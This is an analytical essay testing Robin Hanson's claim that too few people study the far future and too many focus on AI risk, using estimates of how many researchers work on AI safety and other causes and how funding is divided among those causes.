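# How many people think seriously about the far future, and how they are divided among causes

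## The complaint that too few people study the far future and too many of them study AI

A small number of people study what could happen to humanity over the coming decades, centuries and beyond. They work out scenarios, estimate risks and look for things that people alive today could change. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks there are too few of these people and that far too many of them focus on the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe.

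Robin Hanson made both complaints in an interview with Asya Bergal and Robert Long on September 5, 2019, published that November as *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. Bergal and Long worked at AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop and what may follow, and had been asking a series of people whether it was worth putting significant effort into reducing the risk from AI. Much of Hanson's answer was about timing. He expected human-level AI to be at least a century away, and Bergal (2019), introducing the interview, guessed that this explained a lot of his disagreement with people who work on AI risk. AI's progress since then has made his estimate very hard to defend. But when Bergal asked how many people ought to be working on the problem, Hanson said that the number of academics wasn't his main concern. He said that very few people seem willing to think seriously about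 the future, and that a "huge" percentage of them focus on AI risk.

That answer contains two claims, which need different evidence. Checking the claim that too few people study the far future requires knowing how many people do and how valuable one more would be. Checking the claim that too many of them study AI requires knowing what they work on and roughly what a sensible split would be. Hanson's long timeline matters a great deal to the second claim but hardly at all to the first, because someone who expects human-level AI in five years can still agree that too few people study the future.

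In *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a world run by software copies of human brains, Hanson attributed the shortage to poor rewards. He had worked on Xanadu, an early hypertext project, from 1984 to 1993, and he recalls in a passage reproduced in *Book Review* that its members foresaw key features of the Web but gained little money or standing for it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, explains more simply that historians outnumber students of the future because the past leaves writings and artifacts to study. Historians make a similar complaint. *The bonfire of the humanities?* argues that hardly anyone notices slow change, and that even a commission looking for the world's "megatrends" had no historian on it. This evidence is all anecdotal, so it makes a shortage plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

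### A hundred researchers and a hundred thousand fans

In the interview, Hanson supported having some people work on AI risk. He said the right number of people on a problem is never zero, even when it is too early to work on it, because someone who knows the subject has to keep asking whether the time has come. He thought a dozen could be fine. For abstract thinking about what might go wrong, he said ten might be enough and a hundred probably would be. He also gave a reason for having a hundred that has little to do with AI, which was that AI risk researchers had pushed decision theory, the formal study of how to choose, in directions other academics had neglected. He accepted some waste, since he thought universities do a poor job of matching people to topics anyway.

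He objected to what happens outside that small circle, among the tens and hundreds of thousands of people who think about the future on the side. So many of them, he said, focus on AI risk, where he thought they could do little, and are eager to shame everybody else into calling it the priority. He would count it as a big win if those people talked about something else.

Hanson saw two kinds of damage here. One is that attention to AI risk crowds out attention to other scenarios. This assumes that people who focus on AI risk would otherwise think about some other part of the future. Some surely would, but others may have become interested in the future because of AI and would stop thinking about it if AI lost its appeal. If so, their focus on AI takes no attention away from other scenarios.

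The second kind of damage is to credibility. Hanson compared AI risk with space colonization, whose enthusiasts have said for fifty years that the time is now. A sensible person who says so when it is finally true will sound like one more enthusiast. He argued that a hundred experts without a hundred thousand fans could speak carefully and be believed. His example was computer security, where experts give measured warnings without a crowd of fans repeating them. The example is awkward for him because he conceded that most firms ignore those experts and go on having security problems. He also conceded that the fans of AI risk have helped to bring in money and attention. He gave no data on whether early alarm makes people ignore later alarm, so this part of the argument rests on analogy.

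The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A funder can decide how many research posts to pay for, but nobody decides what a hundred thousand people think about in their spare time. Long suggested using the advice on high-impact careers that the organization 80,000 Hours gives to talented young people, and Hanson liked the idea. Hanson would advise them to make up many scenarios, explore each one and report what they find. "The world needs more futurists," he said. He also wanted a twenty-chapter book with only one chapter on AI risk, and thought the conversation would shift if people recommended the book and invited its author to give keynotes.

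It is unclear how many people in the field agreed with him. Bergal told him that many of the people she and Long had talked to thought AI risk was taking too much of this attention. A note in the transcript retracts that claim, because she was relying on private conversations and most of the people interviewed for the project had not said it.

In June 2022 Hanson put a slightly different version of the complaint in writing, in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*. He still doesn't mind small groups with small budgets exploring unlikely scenarios, but he regrets that so many of the people who take the long-term future seriously treat one scenario, in which a single AI suddenly outgrows every rival, as their default picture of AI. Someone who studies AI could meet this objection by studying a more gradual arrival of AI, but would have to change subjects to meet the 2019 objection.

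### Tiny and huge at once

Hanson himself noticed that AI's share depends on the reference group, the people it is a share of. The table uses his round figures of 100 researchers and 100,000 fans, along with a world population of eight billion. Its two sizes for the group of people who think seriously about the future are hypothetical.

| People on AI risk | Reference group | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
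| 100 researchers | 8 billion people | 1 in 80 million |
| 100,000 fans | 8 billion people | 1 in 80,000 |
| 100 researchers | 200,000 people who think seriously about the future | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100,000 fans | the same 200,000 | 1 in 2 |
| 100,000 fans | 1 million, after adding (say) climate scientists and pension planners | 1 in 10 |

So a researcher who says that almost nobody works on AI risk and a critic who says that half of all futurists do can both be right. The last two rows are more troublesome. Both include the same fans, but AI's share falls from a half to a tenth because the definition of who counts is broader.

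A headcount also gives a professional and a hobbyist equal weight. A common correction is to count full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is a year of full-time work or the same amount of part-time work. If each of the 100,000 fans spends two hours of a forty-hour week on AI risk, they add up to 5,000 FTE, fifty times the 100 researchers. This supports Hanson's view that most of the attention lies outside the research field, though it doesn't measure how valuable the fans' hours are.

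### Who counts as a future thinker

The far future is the period beyond ordinary planning, from several decades ahead to the whole remaining history of humanity and its descendants. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy says the long-term projections of many economists and robot designers extend only five years, or maybe twenty. Governments and companies do pay for work on the future, as *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]* (2017) notes, but mostly on the near future.

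Future thinkers are people who do sustained, reasoned work on the far future, paid or unpaid. Their work can be reasoned without being accurate. Hanson put the odds that *The Age of Em* was right in every respect at less than one in a thousand, but his interviewer in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* understood its aim as a futurism as detailed and rigorous as history. Many of the people Hanson calls fans of AI risk wouldn't count as future thinkers, since having opinions about the future isn't sustained work on it. Future thinkers are found mainly in five places.

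Professional futures studies is the oldest of the five. Its practitioners describe several possible futures for companies, governments and the public, and distrust single predictions. According to FARSIGHT, a magazine of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, no particular image of the future has scientific validity, which is why specialists like to say "futures". Marina Gorbis, who ran the Institute for the Future, spoke of "a golden age for futurism" in Axios' *Forecasters are searching the past for clues about the future* (2018). But the clients in that story want to anticipate what comes next, which is seldom several decades away.

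Existential risk research is a younger academic field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A global catastrophic risk, a related concept, is a risk of serious worldwide harm, whether or not humanity would recover. The field covers engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and it draws on many disciplines. For instance, Davies and Roy-Stang, from a cognitive science department in Ottawa, discuss how ordinary errors of judgement could undermine work on AI safety.

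Forecasters in tournaments and on prediction markets assign probabilities to precise questions and track their accuracy. A forecast can be scored only once the answer is known, so most of their questions close within a few years, and only part of their work concerns the far future.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, supplies many of the people who think about the far future and much of their funding. Its longtermist wing holds that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Not all longtermists study AI. Vallinder's *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, for example, uses research on how cultures change to argue against locking in humanity's values too early.

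The rest are independent writers, who publish blogs and books that no employer asked for. In the autumn of 2026, for example, Hanson was blogging mainly about cultural drift, his term for cultural change with no feedback to keep it useful, and occasionally about why aliens might visit Earth. He is also a professor and was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, an existential risk group at Oxford, so adding up the five groups would count him at least twice.

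Sorting these people by subject is no easier. A cause is a problem or subject that people and money can go to, such as pandemics, nuclear war or AI risk. A scenario is narrower. It is a description of one course the future might take, with the consequences worked out. AI risk, as a cause, covers catastrophe from AI that acts against human interests and from people who misuse AI. *The Age of Em* is full of thinking machines, but Hanson offers it as one of the neglected alternatives to AI risk.

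The growth economist Charles Jones is harder to classify. *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), the Chinese translation of his paper on AI and our economic future, looks 25 to 30 years ahead and is mostly about economic growth, with catastrophe as one of several concerns. The AI company Anthropic approached him once the paper was in proof, and since June 30, 2026 he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic. He might be left out of a strict count of future thinkers, but a looser count would include him under AI, and quite possibly under AI risk. He is also a small example of the pull toward AI that Hanson complained about, though one case doesn't establish a trend.

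### Two judgements

To decide whether Hanson is right, we have to judge whether too few people think seriously about the far future, and whether those who do are well divided among causes. Both judgements depend on marginal value, which is what one more person adds to a cause, given those already working on it. If *V*(*n*) is the total value of what *n* people achieve, the marginal value of the *n*th person is *V*(*n*) − *V*(*n* − 1).

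Usually this number falls as *n* grows, because the first person to study a neglected scenario can find its obvious problems in a year, while the thousandth has to look hard for something the others missed. Economists call this diminishing returns. If *V* grew like the logarithm of *n*, for instance, the ten-thousandth person would add about 1% as much as the hundredth. Hanson's suggestion that ten people might be enough for abstract work on AI risk implies that returns there diminish very fast. They needn't diminish from the start, since three people who can criticize each other may well achieve more than three times what one achieves alone.

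Too few people study the far future if one more person would do more good by joining them than by doing other work. They are badly divided among causes if one of them could do more good by moving from one cause to another within the field.

Whether enough people study the far future is a separate question from whether they are divided well among causes. If five causes are equally pressing and respond to effort in the same way, a hundred people split evenly among them are well divided but may still be far too few. A million people may be plenty, even if they are badly divided because 900,000 of them work on one cause. Hanson complains that the real group is both too small and badly divided.

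Correcting AI's share of future thinkers can also worsen the shortage of people working on AI risk. Suppose the world should have 10,000 future thinkers, with 2,000 of them on AI risk, but has only 1,000, with 500 on AI risk. AI's share is then 50 percent instead of 20, but AI risk still needs 1,500 more people. Moving 300 of the 500 to other causes would correct the share but increase the shortage to 1,800.

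## Counting the people who study the far future

The number of people who study the far future depends on how far ahead and how seriously a person must think to be counted, whether unpaid work counts, and whether the work must be aimed at the far future or only bear on it. These choices can change the total by a factor of twenty or more.

AI makes the time horizon hard to apply. Many AI safety researchers expect dangerous systems within a few years, so a count limited to people who study 2060 and beyond would exclude most of them. Yet a catastrophe in 2029 could determine what happens for centuries afterwards. It makes more sense to apply the horizon to an event's consequences than to its date. This would still exclude a consultant who forecasts shoe sales for 2029, since those sales are unlikely to have such lasting effects.

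Seriousness is hard to observe, so the practical substitutes are time spent and written work. Someone who has spent a day a week on a subject for years, and has written down reasoning that others can criticize, is probably serious. Pay is a less reliable sign but much easier to see, so most counts rely on it.

The hardest choice is whether to count people by their aim or by the subject they study. If two people study how to stop chatbots from deceiving their users, one because she fears human extinction and the other because her employer sells a chatbot, they might write much the same papers. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, a count from around the end of 2022, was meant to include only work aimed directly at existential risk. A reader objected that it ignored many researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from the work it included.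 But a count that ignores aims altogether needs some other limit. Climate change will affect people for centuries, and Britain's Office for National Statistics estimated that the country had 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs in 2023, though very few of the people in those jobs spend their time thinking about the 22nd century.

The three definitions below differ on these questions, but all of them apply the time horizon to consequences, require reasoning that others can check, and exclude staff who only support the work.

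| | Strict | Middling | Loose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | At least half of working hours | At least a day a week | At least two hours a week for a year |
| Pay | Paid | Paid or unpaid | Paid or unpaid |
| Place of the far future | The main aim of the work | The subject of the work, whatever the aim | One of several subjects the work bears on |

The researcher who fears extinction meets the strict definition. Her colleague who has a chatbot to sell meets only the middling one. A retired engineer who spends every Sunday writing about asteroid defense also meets the middling definition but not the strict one, because the work is unpaid. Most of Hanson's 100,000 fans of AI risk probably meet none of the three.

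### Ways to count, and how each goes wrong

The most common method is to list every organization in the field, estimate from each team page how many full-time equivalents fit the definition, and add up the results. This misses people who work on the problem in an ordinary university department or company, and it includes people at listed organizations who work on something else. It also favors the countries and languages that the person counting knows best.

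Researchers choose their own subject labels on Google Scholar, so counting the people under a label avoids the problem of affiliation. The label "AI governance" had 45 people in 2022 and over 300 by 2025. Some of that increase is people new to the field, and some is existing researchers, who can easily add a label once a subject becomes fashionable, so the counts are better evidence that a field has grown than of how much it has grown.

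Job advertisements have the same weakness. LinkedIn's chief executive reported that vacancies related to AI safety rose 91% in a year, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news story. Its examples of well-paid AI safety jobs include policy work on protecting children, which would fail the strict definition and usually the middling one. Vacancies also can't be counted as people, because one post can appear several times or stay empty.

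Professional membership lists at least record identifiable people. The Association of Professional Futurists, founded in 2002, has about 500 individual members in 40 countries. Full members have to pass a review in which they document their performance in at least two of seven categories, such as consulting, teaching, writing or a postgraduate degree. The association also has provisional, associate and student members, so the 500 aren't all established professionals. Some futurists join other bodies or none. The World Futures Studies Federation is more academic and the World Future Society more popular, but adding their members to the 500 would count some people two or three times. More importantly, members may not study the far future at all, since a futurist can pass the review having only written five-year scenarios for corporate clients.

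In community surveys, people report what they work on, but it is hard to estimate totals for the whole movement from those who answer. Suppose 2,000 effective altruists answer a survey, 600 of them say they work on AI risk, and the movement has 10,000 engaged members. If the other 8,000 are equally likely to work on AI risk, the total is 3,000. If they are half as likely, it is 1,800. Nobody knows which is right, because the other 8,000 didn't answer. The size of the movement is uncertain too. A rough guess from 2022 put it at up to 10,000 engaged people, with one or two thousand of them focused on longtermism or existential risk.

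A partial fix, borrowed from ecologists who estimate animal populations, is to compare two lists. If one list has *a* names, another has *b*, and *m* names are on both, the estimated total is

*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*.

If a conference list has 500 names, a list of authors has 400, and 100 names are on both, the formula gives an estimate of 2,000 people. It assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. That is plainly false in a small field, where well-known people both go to the conferences and write the papers. This makes the overlap too large, so the estimate is too small. If the same lists shared 200 names, the estimate would be only 1,000.

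### AI safety grows from 400 to 1,100

AI safety has the most detailed count of any cause here. In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety, which is research on making AI systems safe, and 100 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. In September 2025, he updated his estimate to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, or 1,100 in all.

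He used Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool from Google, to find organizations, then went through their websites himself. He looked at each organization's team page, LinkedIn and published work, and made what he described as an intuitive guess at its number of FTEs. The technical list had 70 organizations with 645 FTEs, 620 of them at organizations still active in 2025. The non-technical list had 45 organizations with 489 FTEs. In another version of the post, the totals are 604 active technical FTEs and 500 non-technical ones.

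A few large entries make up much of the count. The UK's AI Security Institute has 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTEs, and the European AI Office has 50 non-technical FTEs. The strict definition covers only the officials who are there because of long-run catastrophe, and a team page doesn't show how many are. Some of the technical entries, such as the training program MATS (20 FTEs), include people who run programs for researchers rather than do research.

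McAleese also fitted growth curves to the years 2010 to 2025. Technical FTEs grew by 21% a year, doubling about every three and a half years, and the number of technical organizations grew by 24% a year. The 21% is probably too low, because he assumed that each organization had always had its current staff, which inflates the early counts. For example, he counted Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, as having 30 safety FTEs that year, the same as in 2025. A reader who had been around in 2015 said that at most 30 people were doing this research then, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high.

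Comparing McAleese's two headline estimates gives faster growth, at 26% a year for technical work (from 300 to 600 people in three years) and 71% a year for non-technical work (from 100 to 500). But this comparison can overstate growth, because some of the difference comes from changes in how he counted. For example, he put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge at 5 people in 2022, calling that conservative, and at 25 in 2025. Someone who works there then said that perhaps a quarter of those 25 belonged in the count, which is about 6, so the actual increase could be one person.

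Other readers found more errors. McAleese had listed the Center for Human-Compatible AI at 10 technical FTEs, but a researcher there estimated that it had 18. Apart Research, which runs AI safety research programs, was in the technical list twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese confirmed the mistake and said he would remove the duplicate.

Together, these three corrections lower the total by only 21 to 51 people, or 2 to 5 percent of 1,100. Removing one of the Apart rows takes off 10 or 40, the Leverhulme correction takes off about 19, and including the Center for Human-Compatible AI adds 8.

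The people missing from the list altogether are a bigger worry. The same researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that McAleese had really counted people at AI safety organizations. Plenty of academics work on safety without such an affiliation, and many Chinese groups were missing, including some that openly call their work AI safety. McAleese accepted the point about affiliation. He said, for example, that his figures would leave out someone who studies language models and splits their time between safety and other work.

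One reader estimated that McAleese's current count of technical researchers may be 50 to 100 percent too low, but the estimate is not very reliable. It rests on the fact that his 2025 data had more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while his 2022 data had fewer than 50 for the same year. The reader took this to mean that McAleese had missed people in 2022 and may still be missing people now. But much of the increase could come from a change in method. In 2022 McAleese assumed that organizations start with one person and grow steadily. An organization founded in 2015 that has 10 people in 2025 would have 2 people in 2016 under the old method and 10 under the new one.

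### The earlier estimate and its wide interval

80,000 Hours reached a similar figure to McAleese's for 2022 but was far more open about the uncertainty. It estimated that about 400 people were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research. The count left out people still building their skills, engineers whose systems might help safety research but weren't mainly designed for it, and people working on other harms from AI, whose work could help indirectly.

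The figure of 400 combines three estimates. One used staff lists from AI Watch, a database of people and organizations in the field. Another adapted a calculation by Gavin Leech, which included a share of academic computer science. The third adapted McAleese's 2022 figures, so the agreement with McAleese isn't independent confirmation.

| Starting point | Technical FTEs: mean (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs: mean (90% interval) |
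| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Leech | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

80,000 Hours took the geometric mean of the three estimates (the cube root of their product), which suits estimates that are as likely to be double the truth as half of it. For technical work this is (196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3), or about 312, and for governance and strategy it is about 107. Together they make 419, which rounds to 400. An ordinary average would have given a total of about 458, because it gives more weight to Leech's 580.

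The technical estimates differ by a factor of three, and a likely reason is how they count academics. Starting from organizations gives a couple of hundred people. Starting from computer science departments and estimating what fraction of their work is relevant gives several hundred, with an upper limit near 2,000. McAleese's critics raised the same issue three years later.

80,000 Hours also estimated the number of complementary roles, such as operations and other support, at about 800, with an interval from 2 to 2,357. That interval is too wide to be much use, and the three definitions here exclude support staff anyway.

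The estimate of 400 took about two days. An earlier estimate of 300 had taken three or four hours, and 80,000 Hours said the increase reflected a better estimate rather than growth. It saw little point in working longer, since 300 and 400 both describe a highly neglected field. That is reasonable for deciding whether AI risk needs more people, but less so for measuring AI's share, which could change severalfold between the two ends of the interval.

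80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* still gives the organization's 2022 estimate as about 300, although that figure was corrected to 400. Growth to 1,100 is a factor of 3.7 from the old figure, but 2.75 from the corrected one.

### What 2026 adds

80,000 Hours now prefers a still higher estimate, that "a few thousand" people work on major AI risks. It thinks 1,100 is probably an undercount, because that figure covers only organizations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi 2026), written for 80,000 Hours, repeats the estimate. The estimate is a judgement about how many people the narrower count missed, and it covers more than the takeover of power by AI systems, so it is closer to the middling definition than to the strict one.

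A recent count exists for one part of the field, the AI companies. Parmy Olson (2026) asked the leading companies how many people they had working on safety, and they declined to say. Olson then turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The count appears in Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, which also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

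McAleese had counted 105 FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined, across both of his lists, and had no entry for xAI. At Anthropic alone, Glass.ai found 119 people and McAleese 40. Six months of hiring can't plausibly explain most of that difference. McAleese looked for teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Glass.ai included people who keep AI tools secure or stop them from harming users' mental health, along with temporary fellows and participants in bug bounties, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. Many of these people would not meet the strict definition.

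Glass.ai may still have missed people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low, and Anthropic added that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. None of them gave an alternative number. They know their staff better than an outside firm does, but they also benefit from looking careful, so their objections are weak evidence without figures to support them.

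If Glass.ai's 373 replaces McAleese's 105, the total for AI safety rises from 1,100 to nearly 1,400. Growth of 21% a year from September 2025 to December 2026 would bring it to about 1,700. The strict definition would exclude some of those people because they run programs or work mainly on present-day harms, but adding the missing academics and Chinese groups would raise the figure again. A range of 800 to 2,500 seems fair for the strict definition. For the middling definition, "a few thousand" is the best guide available, and a range of 2,000 to 6,000 allows for unpaid researchers and some of the 2,000 or more people due to finish AI safety fellowships this year.

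AI safety grantmakers are easier to count. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at the large funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that there are 30 to 60 in the world. A profession that small can be counted by asking its members to list one another. Digital minds and space governance may also be small enough to count this way.

### The other causes

Biosecurity, nuclear risk, digital minds and space governance seem to have no public list like McAleese's for AI safety, so the figures for them below are guesses. They are still worth including, because nobody can estimate AI's share without at least implicitly guessing the size of the other fields.

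In biosecurity, an especially large share of the people whose work is relevant to the far future do it for other reasons. Better detection of new diseases helps against both ordinary pandemics and ones that could end civilization, so much of the policy work is relevant to both. A few hundred people at most probably do this work mainly for the sake of the far future, and many more do it for other reasons. The World Health Organization alone has more than 8,000 employees, as Qureshi notes, though most work on health problems that have little to do with the far future.

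Nuclear risk is similar. Arms control specialists mostly want to prevent a war in their own lifetimes, which is reason enough for their work, and few of them ask whether civilization would recover over the following centuries. The strict count is therefore probably very small compared with the number of experts on nuclear weapons.

General existential risk researchers compare risks or study what the risks have in common. The Future of Humanity Institute, which did a lot of this work, closed in 2024. McAleese lists Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at 3 FTEs, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience at 5 and Forethought at 8, but he counted only their work on AI. A strict total of 50 to 200 people would allow for the rest of their staff and for academics elsewhere.

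Digital minds researchers study whether software could have experiences or interests, and what people would owe it if it did. Space governance concerns the rules for using and settling space. Few people specialize in either subject, but many more work in related professions, as philosophers of mind and scientists of consciousness or as space lawyers. Most space lawyers deal with satellites and debris, and probably only a handful of people are working out who should own other star systems.

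The only solid number is for professional futurists, whose association has 500 members, but membership doesn't show how many of them study the far future. If one member in ten works mainly on the far future, the strict count is 50. If half of them spend a day a week on it, the middling count is 250. Both fractions are invented. The loose count could be well above 500, since many futurists belong to no association.

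The last row of the table covers forecasters and independent writers who don't fit any of the causes. Hardly anyone pays for this work, so the strict definition excludes most of them.

| Group | Strict | Middling | Loose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI risk | 800–2,500 (partly counted) | 2,000–6,000 (partly guessed) | 10,000–100,000 (guess) |
| Biosecurity | 100–400 (guess) | 500–2,000 (guess) | 5,000–30,000 (guess) |
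| Nuclear risk | 50–200 (guess) | 300–1,500 (guess) | 3,000–15,000 (guess) |
| General existential risk research | 50–200 (guess) | 200–600 (guess) | 1,000–5,000 (guess) |
| Digital minds | 20–100 (guess) | 100–400 (guess) | 1,000–5,000 (guess) |
| Space governance | 10–50 (guess) | 50–300 (guess) | 500–3,000 (guess) |
| Professional futurists | 20–100 (guess) | 100–500 (guess) | 500–5,000 (guess above 500) |
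| Other forecasters and independent writers | 20–100 (guess) | 200–1,000 (guess) | 2,000–20,000 (guess) |
| Total, rounded | 1,100–3,700 | 3,500–12,000 | 23,000–183,000 |

The figures are headcounts for late 2026, not full-time equivalents. The difference between the two measures is small in the strict column, where everyone works at least half time, but large in the loose column, which includes anyone who works two hours a week. The upper end for AI risk in the loose column is Hanson's round figure of 100,000 fans, which would be right only if nearly all of them did some reasoned work.

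The totals are sums of the rows, so they count anyone who belongs in two rows twice. Adding all the low ends and all the high ends would normally exaggerate the uncertainty, because separate errors tend to offset each other. But these guesses were made in the same way and could easily all be wrong in the same direction, so the wide totals are safer. The loose total is still about 20 times the strict one at the low end and 50 times at the high end, whereas the largest correction proposed to McAleese's count would only have doubled it.

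## Measuring the share of each cause

AI's share changes with the reference group both in Hanson's round figures and in real estimates. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated the share of effective altruism's people and money that went to each cause in 2019. His estimates appear in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?*, with a warning that they are extremely rough.

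To estimate how people were divided among causes, Todd used the 2019 EA Survey, in which members of the movement rated their own engagement from 1 to 5 and reported which causes they worked on. He applied the split among those at level 5 to an estimated 2,357 people. This gave 430 people working on AI, 96 on biosecurity and 239 on other global catastrophic risks. Another 885 did general work, meaning movement building, rationality and research comparing causes. The remaining 707 worked on subjects such as animal welfare, global poverty and mental health.

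| Reference group in 2019 | AI's share of people | AI's share of money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All causes | 18% (430 of 2,357) | 10% ($40m of $416m) |
| AI, biosecurity, other catastrophic risks and general work | 26% (430 of 1,650) | 34% ($40m of $118m) |
| AI, biosecurity and other catastrophic risks | 56% (430 of 765) | 43% ($40m of $92m) |

Todd used the 10% in the first row to argue that AI didn't dominate effective altruism.

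The first row is a poor test of Hanson's complaint, because people who work on global poverty or farm animals mostly aren't studying the far future. The last row leaves out everyone who thinks about the future in general. The middle row comes closest to the group Hanson had in mind, but more than half of the people in it do general work, and the survey doesn't show what that work was for. A person who runs a reading group to recruit AI safety researchers would probably have answered "movement building". If half of the 885 people doing general work were doing it to support AI safety, AI's share of the middle group would be 53% instead of 26%.

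In October 2021, Todd added a note saying that the headcount of about 2,300 covered people who answered 4 or 5 for engagement, though the text below the note still describes them as those who answered 5. This changes who the 430 people are but hardly affects the shares, because Todd had checked the answers of people at level 4 and found them very similar to those at level 5. The survey also let people name several causes, and Todd scaled the answers to add up to 100%, so not all of the 430 worked only on AI.

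The rough headcounts for late 2026 allow the same calculation for everyone who studies the far future, in or outside effective altruism. Under the strict definition, AI's share is 41% (800 of 1,950) if AI risk is at the low end of its range and every other group is at its high end. With the extremes reversed, it is 90% (2,500 of 2,770). Hanson's word "huge" is fair anywhere in that range. Under the loose definition, the share could be anywhere from 11% to 88%, which is too wide a range to support or refute his claim.

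### What the movement's leaders wanted

Todd then compared the actual division with the one that leading effective altruists said they wanted. To combine people and money, he valued a year of work at $100,000, a guess that he said could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. By this estimate, AI received $40 million in funding and $43 million in labor, or 13% of the movement's total of $652 million.

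The guess about what a year of work is worth affects AI's share less than global poverty's. Valuing a year at $10,000 lowers AI's share to 10%, and valuing it at $1 million raises it to 17%. Going from the lower value to the higher one cuts global poverty's share from 42% to 11%, because that cause had plenty of money but few people.

The ideal shares come from a 2020 survey of people at the EA Coordination Forum, a meeting of the movement's leaders.

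| Cause | Actual share | Leaders' ideal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 13% | 28% |
| Biosecurity | 8% | 9% |
| Other catastrophic risks | 5% | 4% |
| Broad work on the long term | 1% | 9% |
| General research and movement work | 17% | 23% |
| Global poverty | 30% | 9% |

The leaders disagreed with Hanson about AI, since they wanted to more than double its share. Most of the increase would come from global poverty, which isn't part of the group he was complaining about, but they also wanted AI to have a larger share within that group. If only the first four rows count, AI's share would rise from 48% (13 of 27 points) to 56% (28 of 50). Hanson suggested a book with one chapter in twenty on AI risk, which would give it 5%.

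The row for broad work fits Hanson's view better. Broad work improves the long-term future without concentrating on one risk, for example by improving how institutions make decisions or by making war between great powers less likely. Todd thought that fewer than 100 people in the movement were doing it and that hardly anyone was funding it. The leaders wanted about nine times as much, so it was proportionally much further below their ideal than AI was. Todd also thought the first people to enter the area should mostly explore it to find out whether anything there deserved far more money, which is close to Hanson's advice to young people. But better institutions are a different subject from the neglected scenarios that Hanson wanted people to work out.

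The poll is weak evidence about the right division among causes. Staff of longtermist organizations made up much of the meeting, and Todd warned that this may have influenced the answers. People who have chosen to work on AI will tend to think it deserves a larger share. A poll at a similar meeting in 2019 gave nearly the same results, but this adds little support if many of the same people attended both.

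### Where the money goes

A cause's share of people can be very different from its share of money. In Todd's figures for 2019, AI had more than four times as many people as biosecurity but slightly less money. Global health had 44% of the money and only 6% of the most engaged people. Todd attributed this to global health already having charities ready to spend large sums, along with many donors who wouldn't fund anything else, while people working on the other causes were still deciding what to support.

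About $260 million of the $416 million in 2019 came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It has since greatly increased its spending on AI. The figures below are from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety, security and field-building | $168m | $351m | on track for over $1bn |
| Biosecurity | $30m | $65m | over $150m so far |

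AI received 85% of the money for these two programs in 2024 and 84% in 2025, and is on track for a similar share in 2026. Each cause had about $40 million in Todd's 2019 figures for the whole movement, so AI seems to have gained its large lead between 2019 and 2024. Since 2024, AI's budget has grown about sixfold, but its share has barely changed because biosecurity's budget has grown almost as fast.

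However, AI's share of the funder's total giving has risen. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50% from the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). AI's $351 million was therefore about a third of the total, up from roughly a quarter in 2024. For 2026, Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. That is about a sixth of what it expects to commit to AI, although it also funds other global health work. In 2019, the movement as a whole gave more than four times as much to global health as to AI.

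A single year's grants can be misleading because a few of them are so large. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization, almost as much as its entire AI program committed in 2024. Todd averaged three years of grants for this reason.

The growth in money also exaggerates the growth in people. Coefficient Giving encourages AI safety groups to ask for more computing power and for salaries competitive with those at AI companies, so some of the extra money pays for chips or goes to people who already work in the field. But grants can also understate the number of people, because they leave out the hundreds of safety staff whom AI companies pay.

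The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder that recommends grants to the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, gives AI an even larger share, sometimes cited as 86% of its 2025 round. That figure comes from a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) used the websites of all 89 organizations on the fund's list to assign each to one or two causes. Organizations that clearly worked mainly on AI received $28.2 million of the $34.2 million total, or 82%. Adding the full grants of those that did some work on AI brings the amount to $30.6 million, or 89%. The 86% figure is based on the midpoint, $29.4 million.

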